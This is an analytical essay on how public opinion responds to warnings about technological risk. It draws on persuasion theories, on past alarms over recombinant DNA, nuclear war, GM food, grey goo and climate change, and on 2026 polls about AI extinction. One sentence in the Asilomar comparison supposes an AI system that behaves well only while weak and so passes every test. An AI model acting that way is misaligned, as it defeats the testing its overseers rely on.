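On this theory, a newspaper report about extinction would change few minds until people discussed it with someone they trusted. The experts' fame would matter less than whether those trusted people found them credible. The organisers of the Berkeley bootcamp had a similar idea when they hoped to call on popular creators. However, a creator with a million followers is also a mass medium and knows almost none of them. The original studies were about relatives, neighbours and colleagues, so their results may not apply to creators.

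Critics have mainly attacked the conclusion that many researchers drew from this work, that the media themselves have little effect. Gitlin, in *Media Sociology*, objected that Lazarsfeld's school had looked only for short-term, measurable changes in individuals. Such studies would miss gradual shifts in what opinions seem respectable. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, argued that errors in survey answers about how much news people follow hide real effects. When he corrected for these errors in data from the 1980 presidential campaign, he found several strong effects of media exposure, especially from network television.

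### Who changes their mind

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller published the receive-accept-sample (RAS) model to explain whose opinions a message will change. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, call it the most influential theory of how people form opinions.

People receive a message if they notice and understand it, and then they accept or reject it. They tend to reject a message that conflicts with their values, but only if they can see the conflict, which a politician or commentator usually has to point out. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, so they are more likely to hear about the conflict and are harder to persuade. Each message people accept adds a consideration, which is a reason for or against something. When a pollster calls, people answer with a rough average of the considerations that come to mind. Zaller's *Basic processes of "attitude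 change"* (1992) therefore describes a change of attitude as a change in the balance of considerations, not a conversion.

The first two steps give a formula:

chance of opinion change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Three hypothetical people would each have reason to dislike a message if they thought about it. The first ignores the news and has a 0.2 chance of receiving the message, but a 0.7 chance of accepting it if they do. The second follows the news now and then, and has a 0.5 chance of receiving the message and a 0.5 chance of then accepting it. The third follows the news closely and has a 0.9 chance of receiving the message, but only a 0.2 chance of then accepting it. The "Ordinary message" column in the table below shows the results.

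| Attention to the news | Ordinary message | Message that nearly everyone receives | Message that gives nobody a reason to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Moderate | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| High | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |

With an ordinary message, moderately attentive people are the most likely to change their minds. Inattentive people would be easy to persuade but seldom hear the message, while the most attentive nearly always hear it but know reasons to reject it. The other columns use the same invented numbers to show how the result changes with the message. If the message reaches nearly everyone, the least attentive people are the most likely to change their minds. If nobody has a reason to resist it, the most attentive people are.

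When elites (the experts, company leaders, politicians and journalists whom most people hear) agree, people offer little resistance to their messages. Support for the shared position then rises with attention to politics, which Zaller calls the mainstream effect. His example in *The mainstream and polarization effects* (1992) is President Nixon's decision in 1971 to control wages and prices, which commentators of all political views welcomed. When elites disagree, attentive people on each side hear both messages and accept the one that suits their values, while inattentive people hear little of either. Opinion then polarises, most of all among the best informed. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show that American views of the Vietnam War followed the first pattern in 1964 and the second by 1970.

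Elites disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, but for years they did not divide along party lines. Geoffrey Hinton's warning in 2023 gave Republicans little indication of whether a Republican should believe it. In that situation, Zaller's model suggests that warnings should at first persuade attentive people in both parties. If party leaders later took opposite sides, the same attentive people would be the first to split. A warning that dominated the headlines could also reach people who normally ignore the news, and they would have the fewest reasons to reject it.

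The model's predictions depend on how loud and familiar a message is assumed to be, and Dobrzynska and Blais complain that this makes it too easy to explain any result afterwards. They tested the model on the Canadian election of 1988, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. Interviewers had spoken to about 80 voters on each of the campaign's 47 days. The data fitted the model's first step well. Of the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But awareness did not make voters more likely to match their opinion of the agreement to their values. Among those inclined to oppose it, estimated support fell over the campaign by 66 percentage points for the least aware and 55 for the most aware. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, proposed as a general rule that all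 parts of the public change their opinions together.

Zaller has withdrawn some of his own claims. His book contained a parable about the imaginary Purple Land, where science-minded experts suggested good policies to the parties. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) says the parable has not held up, because interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians do more than such experts to start new party policies. He still thinks his model of how people receive and accept messages works. If he is right on both points, AI researchers are badly placed to lead opinion by themselves and will need organised groups or politicians to take up their cause.

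Zaller also concedes that elites cannot easily change some opinions, such as hatred of taxes, and that politicians often follow what they think voters would come to want. Geoffrey Miller suggests that films have already taught adults to fear artificial minds. That fear would be an opinion of this kind, and polls might miss it until an event brought it out. Zaller makes another concession that is less encouraging for campaigners, citing Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote.

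### How a risk grows or shrinks on the way

Experts and the public often disagree about how serious a risk is. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why by comparing information about a risk to a radio signal passing through a series of amplifiers. An event such as an accident or a scientific report sends out signals about a risk. Scientists, journalists, campaign groups, government agencies and friends each pick out some of the signals, interpret them and pass on an altered version. People compare what they hear with the views of those around them and decide whether to act. Their reactions can cause lawsuits, new regulations or a fall in sales, which become news and spread the effects to other companies and industries.

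The process can also make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of smoking, which worried people less than its death toll would justify. The outcome depends on how much information there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images it calls up. Kasperson and colleagues expected disputes among experts to make people more worried, at least about a risk people already feared, because listeners conclude that nobody understands it. Zaller would expect a dispute to divide the public if each side had its own experts. So critics who answer every warning about AI might reassure people, split them or frighten them further, depending on which theory is right.

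People also react to what an event seems to reveal. A train crash may kill many people and cause little alarm because people understand trains, but a small accident with an unfamiliar technology suggests that worse will follow. Kasperson and colleagues list company officials resigning for reasons of conscience among the events that could send an especially strong signal. They suggest that the public will conclude that the managers are hiding the risks and cannot be trusted. By this reasoning, a warning from insiders who give up their jobs should have more effect than the same warning from a professor, even if it contains no new evidence about AI.

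There is some evidence that amplification happens. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk sounded greater as the message was retold. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification does much to shape the events' social and economic effects, but that the extent of amplification depends systematically on the kind of hazard.

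Kasperson and colleagues called their work a fledgling framework, and it is weak as a forecasting tool because it can account for both a public that panics and one that stays calm. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* objects that it has never been clear whether people are supposed to be amplifying the risk itself or the news coverage of it. This objection applies especially to AI. Saying that the public exaggerates a risk requires an expert estimate for comparison, and AI experts disagree. Some of the field's most eminent scientists rank AI with nuclear war, while most of their colleagues see no imminent danger.

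### How long attention lasts

Even a warning that people hear and believe may not hold their interest. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. At first only experts and a few interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is still confident that society can solve the problem. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They become discouraged or bored, and a newer issue draws their attention. Finally, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest. The agencies and laws created during the period of high interest usually survive, so the problem does not return to its original state.

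Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it much, if its causes also brought benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting in itself. Existential risk from AI meets the first condition because nobody has yet suffered from it, and the second because many people use and like AI. The third is doubtful, since new AI systems keep producing surprises for journalists to write about.

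Downs based his account on observations of American politics and gave no fixed length for any stage, so it is hard to disprove. He also expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most problems. Press attention to AI danger has come in at least three waves, in 2014, 2023 and 2026, and the second was much larger than the first, so a single rise and fall does not describe that history well. Still, campaigners who expect the latest wave to last would need to explain why voters will not lose interest once they understand what they would have to give up to stop AI, since Downs described that happening with other problems.

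## What happened with earlier technologies

Downs's cycle describes one way a public alarm can end, but alarms over earlier technologies ended in several ways. Experts' fears about gene splicing reached the public in the 1970s, fears about nuclear war peaked in the early 1980s, and climate change became a public issue in 1988. Fears about genetically modified food and microscopic robots followed around 2000. All five cases are well known, so they can't be used to estimate how often warnings go unnoticed. They are more useful for studying how people respond to warnings they have heard.

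### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, and later described the field as being in a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued its first rules on such experiments.

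The discussion stayed among biologists for two years. In June 1973 a speaker at a conference described an enzyme that made splicing DNA easy, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger and published their request. A year later a committee under Berg held a press conference and asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. All but four or five of the scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards, and an NIH committee adopted their statement as interim rules the next day.

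Lawyers at Asilomar had warned the scientists that the public would want a say. In June 1976, when Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, a local newspaper in Massachusetts ran the cover line "Biohazards at Harvard". Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, called a public hearing, which residents picketed with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". Councillors asked the scientists whether there was zero risk, and the scientists answered in probabilities, which was poorly received. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told the local news site Cambridge Day that people had taken the scientists' voluntary pause as an admission of guilt.

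The council halted the research for three months, then for another three, and gave the question to a board of residents with no experience of biological research. They included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The board decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and joined the other eight council members in voting for the board's plan.

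Eight other cities and two states passed laws. Four congressional committees held hearings in 1977 and two major bills got through committee, but Congress passed no law. *Legislative the Laboratories* (Sullivan) reported that legislation was advancing just as many of the scientists who had first raised the alarm were becoming convinced that the work was safe. Some of them were lobbying against the strictest proposals. The NIH loosened its rules in 1978 and twice in 1980. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a report for Congress, recorded that in 1981 the agency exempted research on the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of the studies.

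The Cambridge case supports the idea that ordinary people can judge a technical danger, but the board's members had months to study one question and heard both sides in person. Hardly anyone who reads a headline about AI has that much time or hears from both sides in person.

### Nuclear war in 1983

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires after a nuclear war would cut midday sunlight by at least half. The astronomer Carl Sagan had noticed that a dust storm on Mars cooled the planet's surface. In models he ran with four colleagues, temperatures on Earth fell to −25°C after a large nuclear war. Crops would fail, and humanity might not survive. The team called this nuclear winter and discussed it with other scientists at an informal review meeting in April 1983.

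Sagan announced the nuclear winter theory on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, with help from a public relations firm. The technical paper appeared in *Science* more than a month later. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, points out that the article's remedy was small compared with the danger it described. A box headed "Something you can do" suggested writing to the American and Soviet leaders.

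Three weeks later the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, an agreement by both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties, hoping to gain recruits. Conservatives predicted hysteria. According to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), both groups had misjudged the audience. Telephone lines for distressed viewers received few calls, and committed supporters and opponents of the freeze each saw the film as confirming what they already believed.

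An unusually large number of researchers planned to study the public's reaction to *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change much. The one surprise was a small rise in support for President Reagan, whose policies the film seemed to criticise.

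Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, interviewed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second interviews, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving it lower and felt less able to help prevent it, but were more likely to say they intended to do something. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched, so the publicity probably mattered as well as the film.

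*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of the research, lists more than a dozen studies that found the film had no effect on the policies people wanted. One reason is that 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze. Fiske sums up what they did about this opinion as "Most people do nothing." Activists held only slightly stronger views than everyone else. They differed mainly in thinking about the subject often and in believing that political action could work. The film made people think more about nuclear war for several weeks, but if Schofield and Pavelchak are right, it also weakened their belief that political action could work.

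According to Powell, polls that repeated the same question found that the share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51% in June 1983 to 59% in late September and 60% in December. Most of the rise came after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, but before the *Parade* article and the film. In a December survey, 18% named nuclear war as the country's main concern and 52% named the economy.

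These results weaken the explanation that Trippenbach and colleagues gave for the film's effect on public opinion, because there was little effect to explain.

The film may have had more effect on the president. Reagan saw it at Camp David a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig argues in *The Day After* (2023) that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to sharply reverse his rhetoric and policy. Overpeck finds no immediate change, since Reagan went on placing missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of missiles, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leader, so it is hard to credit the treaty to a film from four years earlier.

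### Genetically modified food in Britain

British regulators approved genetically modified (GM) foods one at a time in the 1990s, and most of the scientists who advised them saw no special danger in eating them. Some ecologists worried about what the crops would do to farmland wildlife. Shoppers seemed relaxed, and a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes sold well at two supermarket chains from 1996.

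In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at a research institute in Aberdeen, said on television that rats had suffered damage after eating a genetically modified potato that had not been approved for sale. His institute suspended him, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged the experiment unsound. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published the study in October 1999 despite what the NZ Herald called its "lack of scientific rigour".

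The story became much bigger in February 1999, when a group of scientists publicly defended Pusztai. GM food then led the news for two weeks, according to GRAIN (1999), a group that campaigns against GM crops. Tabloids wrote of "Frankenstein" foods, and Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's London home. Several newspapers started campaigns. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (2000) found that these papers printed about as much on GM food as the others, but that they took up the subject and each new issue first, ran more dramatic headlines and printed a higher proportion of commentary.

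News coverage of genetically modified (GM) food had a measurable effect on British attitudes. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) used data from before, during and after the peak in reporting. People thought GM food riskier as coverage grew, and less risky again as it shrank. But they also came to see fewer benefits in it, and still did a year later. A poll that measures only perceived risk could therefore suggest that an alarm has passed when people still see less benefit in the technology.

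British shoppers could refuse to buy genetically modified (GM) food without waiting for Parliament to act. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and the large supermarkets followed in 1999. The government and the industry then agreed to delay commercial planting while researchers tested the effects on wildlife, and European governments stopped approving new GM crops until 2004. Many Britons also remembered that ministers had assured them beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably passed to people.

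Americans had no such experience and mostly went on eating GM food, even though most did not share scientists' view that it was safe. In Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists’ Views on Science and Society* (2015), 88% of scientists but 37% of the American public said GM food was safe to eat. Distrust of a technology may therefore have little effect on sales until something prompts shoppers and retailers to act on it.

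### Nanotechnology and "grey goo"

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build copies of themselves. If they escaped, he wrote, they might consume all living things and leave only more machines, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". For more than a decade the idea interested mainly enthusiasts, and many chemists thought such machines were impossible.

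The idea reached a wider audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* magazine that some research was too dangerous to pursue. Michael Crichton's 2002 thriller *Prey* was about a murderous swarm of tiny machines. Newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, although he later denied using the expression. Environmental groups asked for a moratorium, and officials feared a repeat of the controversy over GM food.

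The public barely noticed experts' fears about nanotechnology. In a British survey for the Royal Society in early 2004, only 29% of people had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could say roughly what it was. Of that 19%, 68% expected it to improve life and 4% expected it to make life worse. That summer, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported that self-copying machines were too remote a prospect to regulate, and recommended testing ordinary nanoparticles as new chemicals. Drexler himself argued in 2004 that nobody needed self-copying machines to manufacture things, and said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". Governments kept increasing their budgets for nanotechnology research.

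### Climate change in the United States

Scientists advising President Johnson described the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1965, and a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated its size in 1979. Global warming became national news in June 1988, during a heatwave, when James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not natural variation. The issue was not yet partisan, and George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to act on it.

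Over the next two decades, scientists increasingly agreed that human activity was warming the planet. The historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 research abstracts published from 1993 to 2003 and found none that rejected this view. Meanwhile, conservative think tanks and groups funded by fossil fuel companies disputed the science, especially after governments negotiated limits on emissions at Kyoto in 1997.

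In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. The gap had opened mainly because more Democrats had come to say so, but the Republican share then fell to about three in ten by 2010.

Much of this does not show up in national averages. *Public Attitudes About Specific S&T-Related Issues*, a survey of the polling up to 2007, found that over the same period a growing share of Americans realised that most scientists thought the world was warming. But the share who thought people were mainly responsible had not changed since 2001. In Pew's 2015 comparison, 87% of scientists and 50% of the public said humans were mostly responsible.

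Democrats and Republicans with more education disagreed more about climate change than those with less. Among Democrats in a 2008 Pew poll, 75% of college graduates and 52% of non-graduates said that human activity was warming the earth. Among Republicans, 19% of graduates and 31% of non-graduates said so. Zaller's model predicts this pattern when elites disagree. The pattern also makes ignorance a poor explanation for the split. The polls are consistent with Seth Herd's warning about polarisation in *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, but they cannot separate the effect of scientists' tone from that of party leaders and industry campaigns.

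Climate policy came to divide along party lines. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the economy, so the early obstacle was cost rather than partisanship. A 2009 bill to cap emissions passed the House with eight Republican votes but never reached a vote in the Senate. Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 without a single Republican vote, and Republicans cut many of them in 2025. Even apart from the party dispute, public concern was modest. In 2017, 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about the loss of tropical rain forests, and fewer worried that much about climate change, according to the National Science Foundation's *Science and Technology*.

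### Comparing the cases with AI

| Case | Was the harm visible? | Did experts agree? | Did parties take sides? | Could people act directly? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | Divided at first, then mostly reassured | No | Yes, through city councils | Research continued under rules that soon loosened |
| Nuclear war | Yes, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | On the horror, but not on policy | Partly, over the freeze | Hardly | No clear effect of the film on policy |
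| GM food in Britain | No confirmed illness | Most saw little danger in eating it | Only briefly | Yes, as shoppers | Shops dropped it and planting stopped |
| Grey goo | No | Most thought it remote or impossible | No | Few people tried | Funding grew |
| Climate change in the US | Slowly | Increasingly | Yes | Only a little | Laws that changed with the party in power |

People objected to some technologies before anyone was known to have been hurt. Cambridge halted recombinant DNA research although nobody had fallen ill from it, and Britain's supermarkets dropped GM ingredients without a confirmed case of harm. Yet most Americans did nothing about nuclear weapons, even after the weapons had destroyed two cities. The clearest difference is that a Cambridge councillor could vote on a nearby laboratory and a British shopper could choose another brand. Five cases can't establish a rule, but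 Fiske's finding about activists also suggests that people act when they think acting will work.

Acting against GM food also required little sacrifice, since a supermarket could replace GM soya without its customers noticing. By contrast, someone who gives up a chatbot loses something useful, and its maker can keep training more powerful models with money from investors and business customers. A town that refuses a data centre has powers more like those of Cambridge, but the company can build elsewhere, and the town's decision is more likely to be about electricity and noise than about human extinction.

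Climate science became a partisan issue even though experts largely agreed. In Cambridge, Nobel laureates argued on both sides of the dispute over recombinant DNA, yet the residents' board was unanimous. Recombinant DNA had no established industry to defend it in the mid-1970s, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique three months before Asilomar. Climate policy threatened existing businesses and required taxes or regulation, which many conservatives already opposed. AI resembles climate change in the money at stake, but the heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and oil companies never did anything comparable. Climate scientists could also point to a growing temperature record, while warnings about superintelligence concern something that nobody has yet built.

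Asilomar appeals to people who want AI researchers to pause. The biologists who paused the experiments were the ones doing them, and most depended on public grants. They could also use weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories to test whether the experiments were dangerous, and the results reassured them. AI companies are in a different position. They compete for customers and investors, and a system that behaves well only while it is weak enough to be stopped could pass every test before it grows stronger. Nuclear weapons are also a poor match. Two governments owned nearly all of them and everyone knew what they did, so the public argued about how to prevent a war, whereas people still disagree about whether AI could kill everyone.

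Grey goo is weak evidence that the public will shrug off talk of extinction, because most people never heard of it and the self-replicating machines were never built. People who already use AI at work and see their children use it will keep having reasons to think about it, even if every expert stops warning about it.

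## Why polls on AI extinction give different answers

Three polls of American adults in autumn 2026 produced very different figures for how many people fear that AI could end humanity. The pollsters had asked different questions, and the reports of their results added up the answers differently. In one poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In another, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the third, 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

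### Three polls from autumn 2026

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Quinnipiac normally polls by telephone. For its May survey, interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

The 63% comes from a poll by Public First, a London research firm, for the news outlet Politico. The firm surveyed 2,064 adults online, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), while warnings from Anthropic staff were in the headlines.

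The 33% comes from a poll that Ipsos ran for ABC and The Washington Post, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). It combines the answers "high" and "very high", according to udn's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Taiwanese report on the poll. Ipsos interviewed 2,545 members of its KnowledgePanel, which it recruits by random sampling instead of accepting volunteers, according to a note on the method in the copy of ABC's article carried by The Pulse of NH, a local news site.

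| | Quinnipiac | Politico/Public First | ABC/Post/Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, as reported | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | How high the risk is of human extinction due to the growth of AI |
| Answers | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% | Almost certain 17%, significant risk 20%, moderate risk 26%, lower risk or no answer 37% | High or very high risk 33%, lower risk or no answer 67% |
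| Headline figure | 73% | 63% | 33% |
| Strongest answers only | 38% | 37% | 33% |
| Date | Released 30 September | 13–15 September | 9–13 October |
| Method | Telephone (its usual method) | Online | Online, random recruitment |

Most of the gap disappears if you count only the strongest answers. About 38% were very concerned, 37% thought the risk was significant or destruction almost certain, and 33% thought the risk was high or very high. The two larger headline figures also include people who gave milder answers, such as "somewhat concerned" or "moderate risk". The close match may be partly luck, since being very concerned about something is different from thinking it likely.

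Quinnipiac's wording is also the easiest to agree with. Something that "could potentially threaten" human survival may never happen, and people may survive it if it does. It also doesn't have to involve an AI that escapes control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In a YouGov survey from the same month, most Americans worried about both kinds of harm, but more worried about misuse, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a government or a terrorist using AI to cause harm.

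Ipsos asked about extinction along with several other risks, and people may have judged extinction against those. Far more people saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%), eliminate many jobs (65%) or leave people unable to make their own decisions (62%) than saw a high risk of extinction. The poll also took place a month after Politico's, so a little of the difference could be a real change in opinion, but the two polls asked different questions, so comparing them can't confirm that.

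News reports can make a result even vaguer. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". But someone who answers that the risk is very low also accepts that AI could destroy humanity.

Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report. These figures are comparable because the question and the dates were the same.

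### Concern and probability

A question that begins "How concerned are you" mixes up how likely people think something is and how bad it would be. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation close to effective altruism, made this objection to a YouGov poll from that April, in which 18% of Americans said they were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. They could have meant that they thought it likely, that it would be terrible, or that they often worried about it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may be "very concerned" because everyone would die, while someone who puts it at one in five may be "not so concerned" because he expects to die before it happens.

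Rethink Priorities asked about worry and likelihood separately in an online survey of 2,444 American adults in April 2023. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. These effects ranged from lost jobs to extinction, so daily worry about extinction alone is unlikely to have been more common.

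Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry better than believing in extinction did. People who say they are "concerned" may therefore be expressing general unease. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). That is only seven points more than the share concerned about human survival six months later.

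Rethink Priorities got much lower figures when it asked how likely extinction was. In its poll, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". YouGov had set no time limit, and 17% of its respondents thought extinction by AI was very likely and 27% somewhat likely. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a May Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation. A journalist that spring could therefore have cited a real poll to report that 9%, 44% or 61% of Americans expected or feared a catastrophe.

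People might also hide their true opinion for fear of sounding hysterical or naive. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of Americans thought extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, slightly more than the 9% who said so themselves. A few people may have been holding back, or respondents may have overestimated how worried others were. Either way, the median guess was much nearer to 9% than to 61%.

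### Rank among other threats

Answers differ again when polls ask people to compare threats. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to choose from a list up to three threats that were "the most likely to cause human extinction".

| Cause | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% |
| Pandemic | 26% |
| Asteroid or meteor | 22% |
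| AI or robots | 16% |
| Volcano, tsunami or similar | 15% |
| Religious apocalypse | 12% |
| Loss of the bees | 11% |

AI came fifth with 16%, just ahead of volcanoes, when people could choose three threats. In 2023 Rethink Priorities had offered a shorter list and allowed only one choice, and 4% chose AI and 42% nuclear war. The rise from 4% to 16% isn't evidence that fear of AI grew, because the extra choices let people name threats they consider second or third. A low rank also doesn't mean people think a threat is improbable. Someone who sees a serious risk from AI but greater ones from nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic would leave AI out of their three choices.

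### Importance without prompting

All these questions mention extinction, so none of them measures how much people think about it unprompted. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, came closer with a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

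A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues. About 2% thought it likely and did rank AI that highly, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Voters in general were almost as likely to do so, so expecting extinction had little or no connection with treating AI as a political priority.

One explanation is that belief in the risk of extinction is shallow. Another is that people hold it sincerely but see nothing to be done, as Fiske found with nuclear war in the 1980s. Asking about priorities doesn't show which explanation is right. Open questions may help, because respondents who bring up extinction aren't choosing it from a list. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered questions about AI aloud, and the researchers sorted their answers. But because the questions were about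 AI, the answers don't show how much AI matters to people compared with prices or health care.

### What people reject when they disagree

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities polled Americans on this statement, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. This is compatible with the low probabilities of extinction that respondents gave in its April 2023 poll, because people can want to reduce a risk they think is unlikely.

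For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new group of people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed with the statement. The researchers sorted the comments by theme, and some fitted more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Nuclear war is far worse, and climate change is closer |
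| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The fear is overblown, though AI may do other harm |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | A machine does only what people program it to do |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace the technology |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | A computer has no consciousness or emotions |
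| It is science fiction | 2.9% | The worriers watch too many films |

Fewer than a quarter of those who disagreed said outright that AI would not cause extinction. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and some of them might well support action against the risk. Younger people were especially likely to say that other problems mattered more (43.3%, compared with 27.8% of older people). So we can't assume that the 26% who disagreed dismiss the danger or that the 59% who agreed expect it. Those who agreed often commented briefly, and many just repeated that AI was risky and people should take it seriously.

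### Agreement bias and opinions made up on the spot

Some people tend to agree with any statement, particularly if they have no settled view. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, and it probably raised the 59%. A fair test would give half the sample the opposite statement, such as that extinction from AI should not be a global priority.

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) shows how easily people agree with statements about both the harms and the benefits of AI. In its survey, 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both. They may have been right, since a technology can have both kinds of outcome, but a report that gave only one of these figures would mislead.

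Many people may have had no opinion until the pollster asked for one. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 40% said they understood the issues surrounding AI "not very much" or "not at all", but only 10% answered "don't know" when asked what was most likely to cause human extinction. If Zaller is right that people answer by averaging whatever considerations come to mind, their answers depend partly on the considerations the question brings up.

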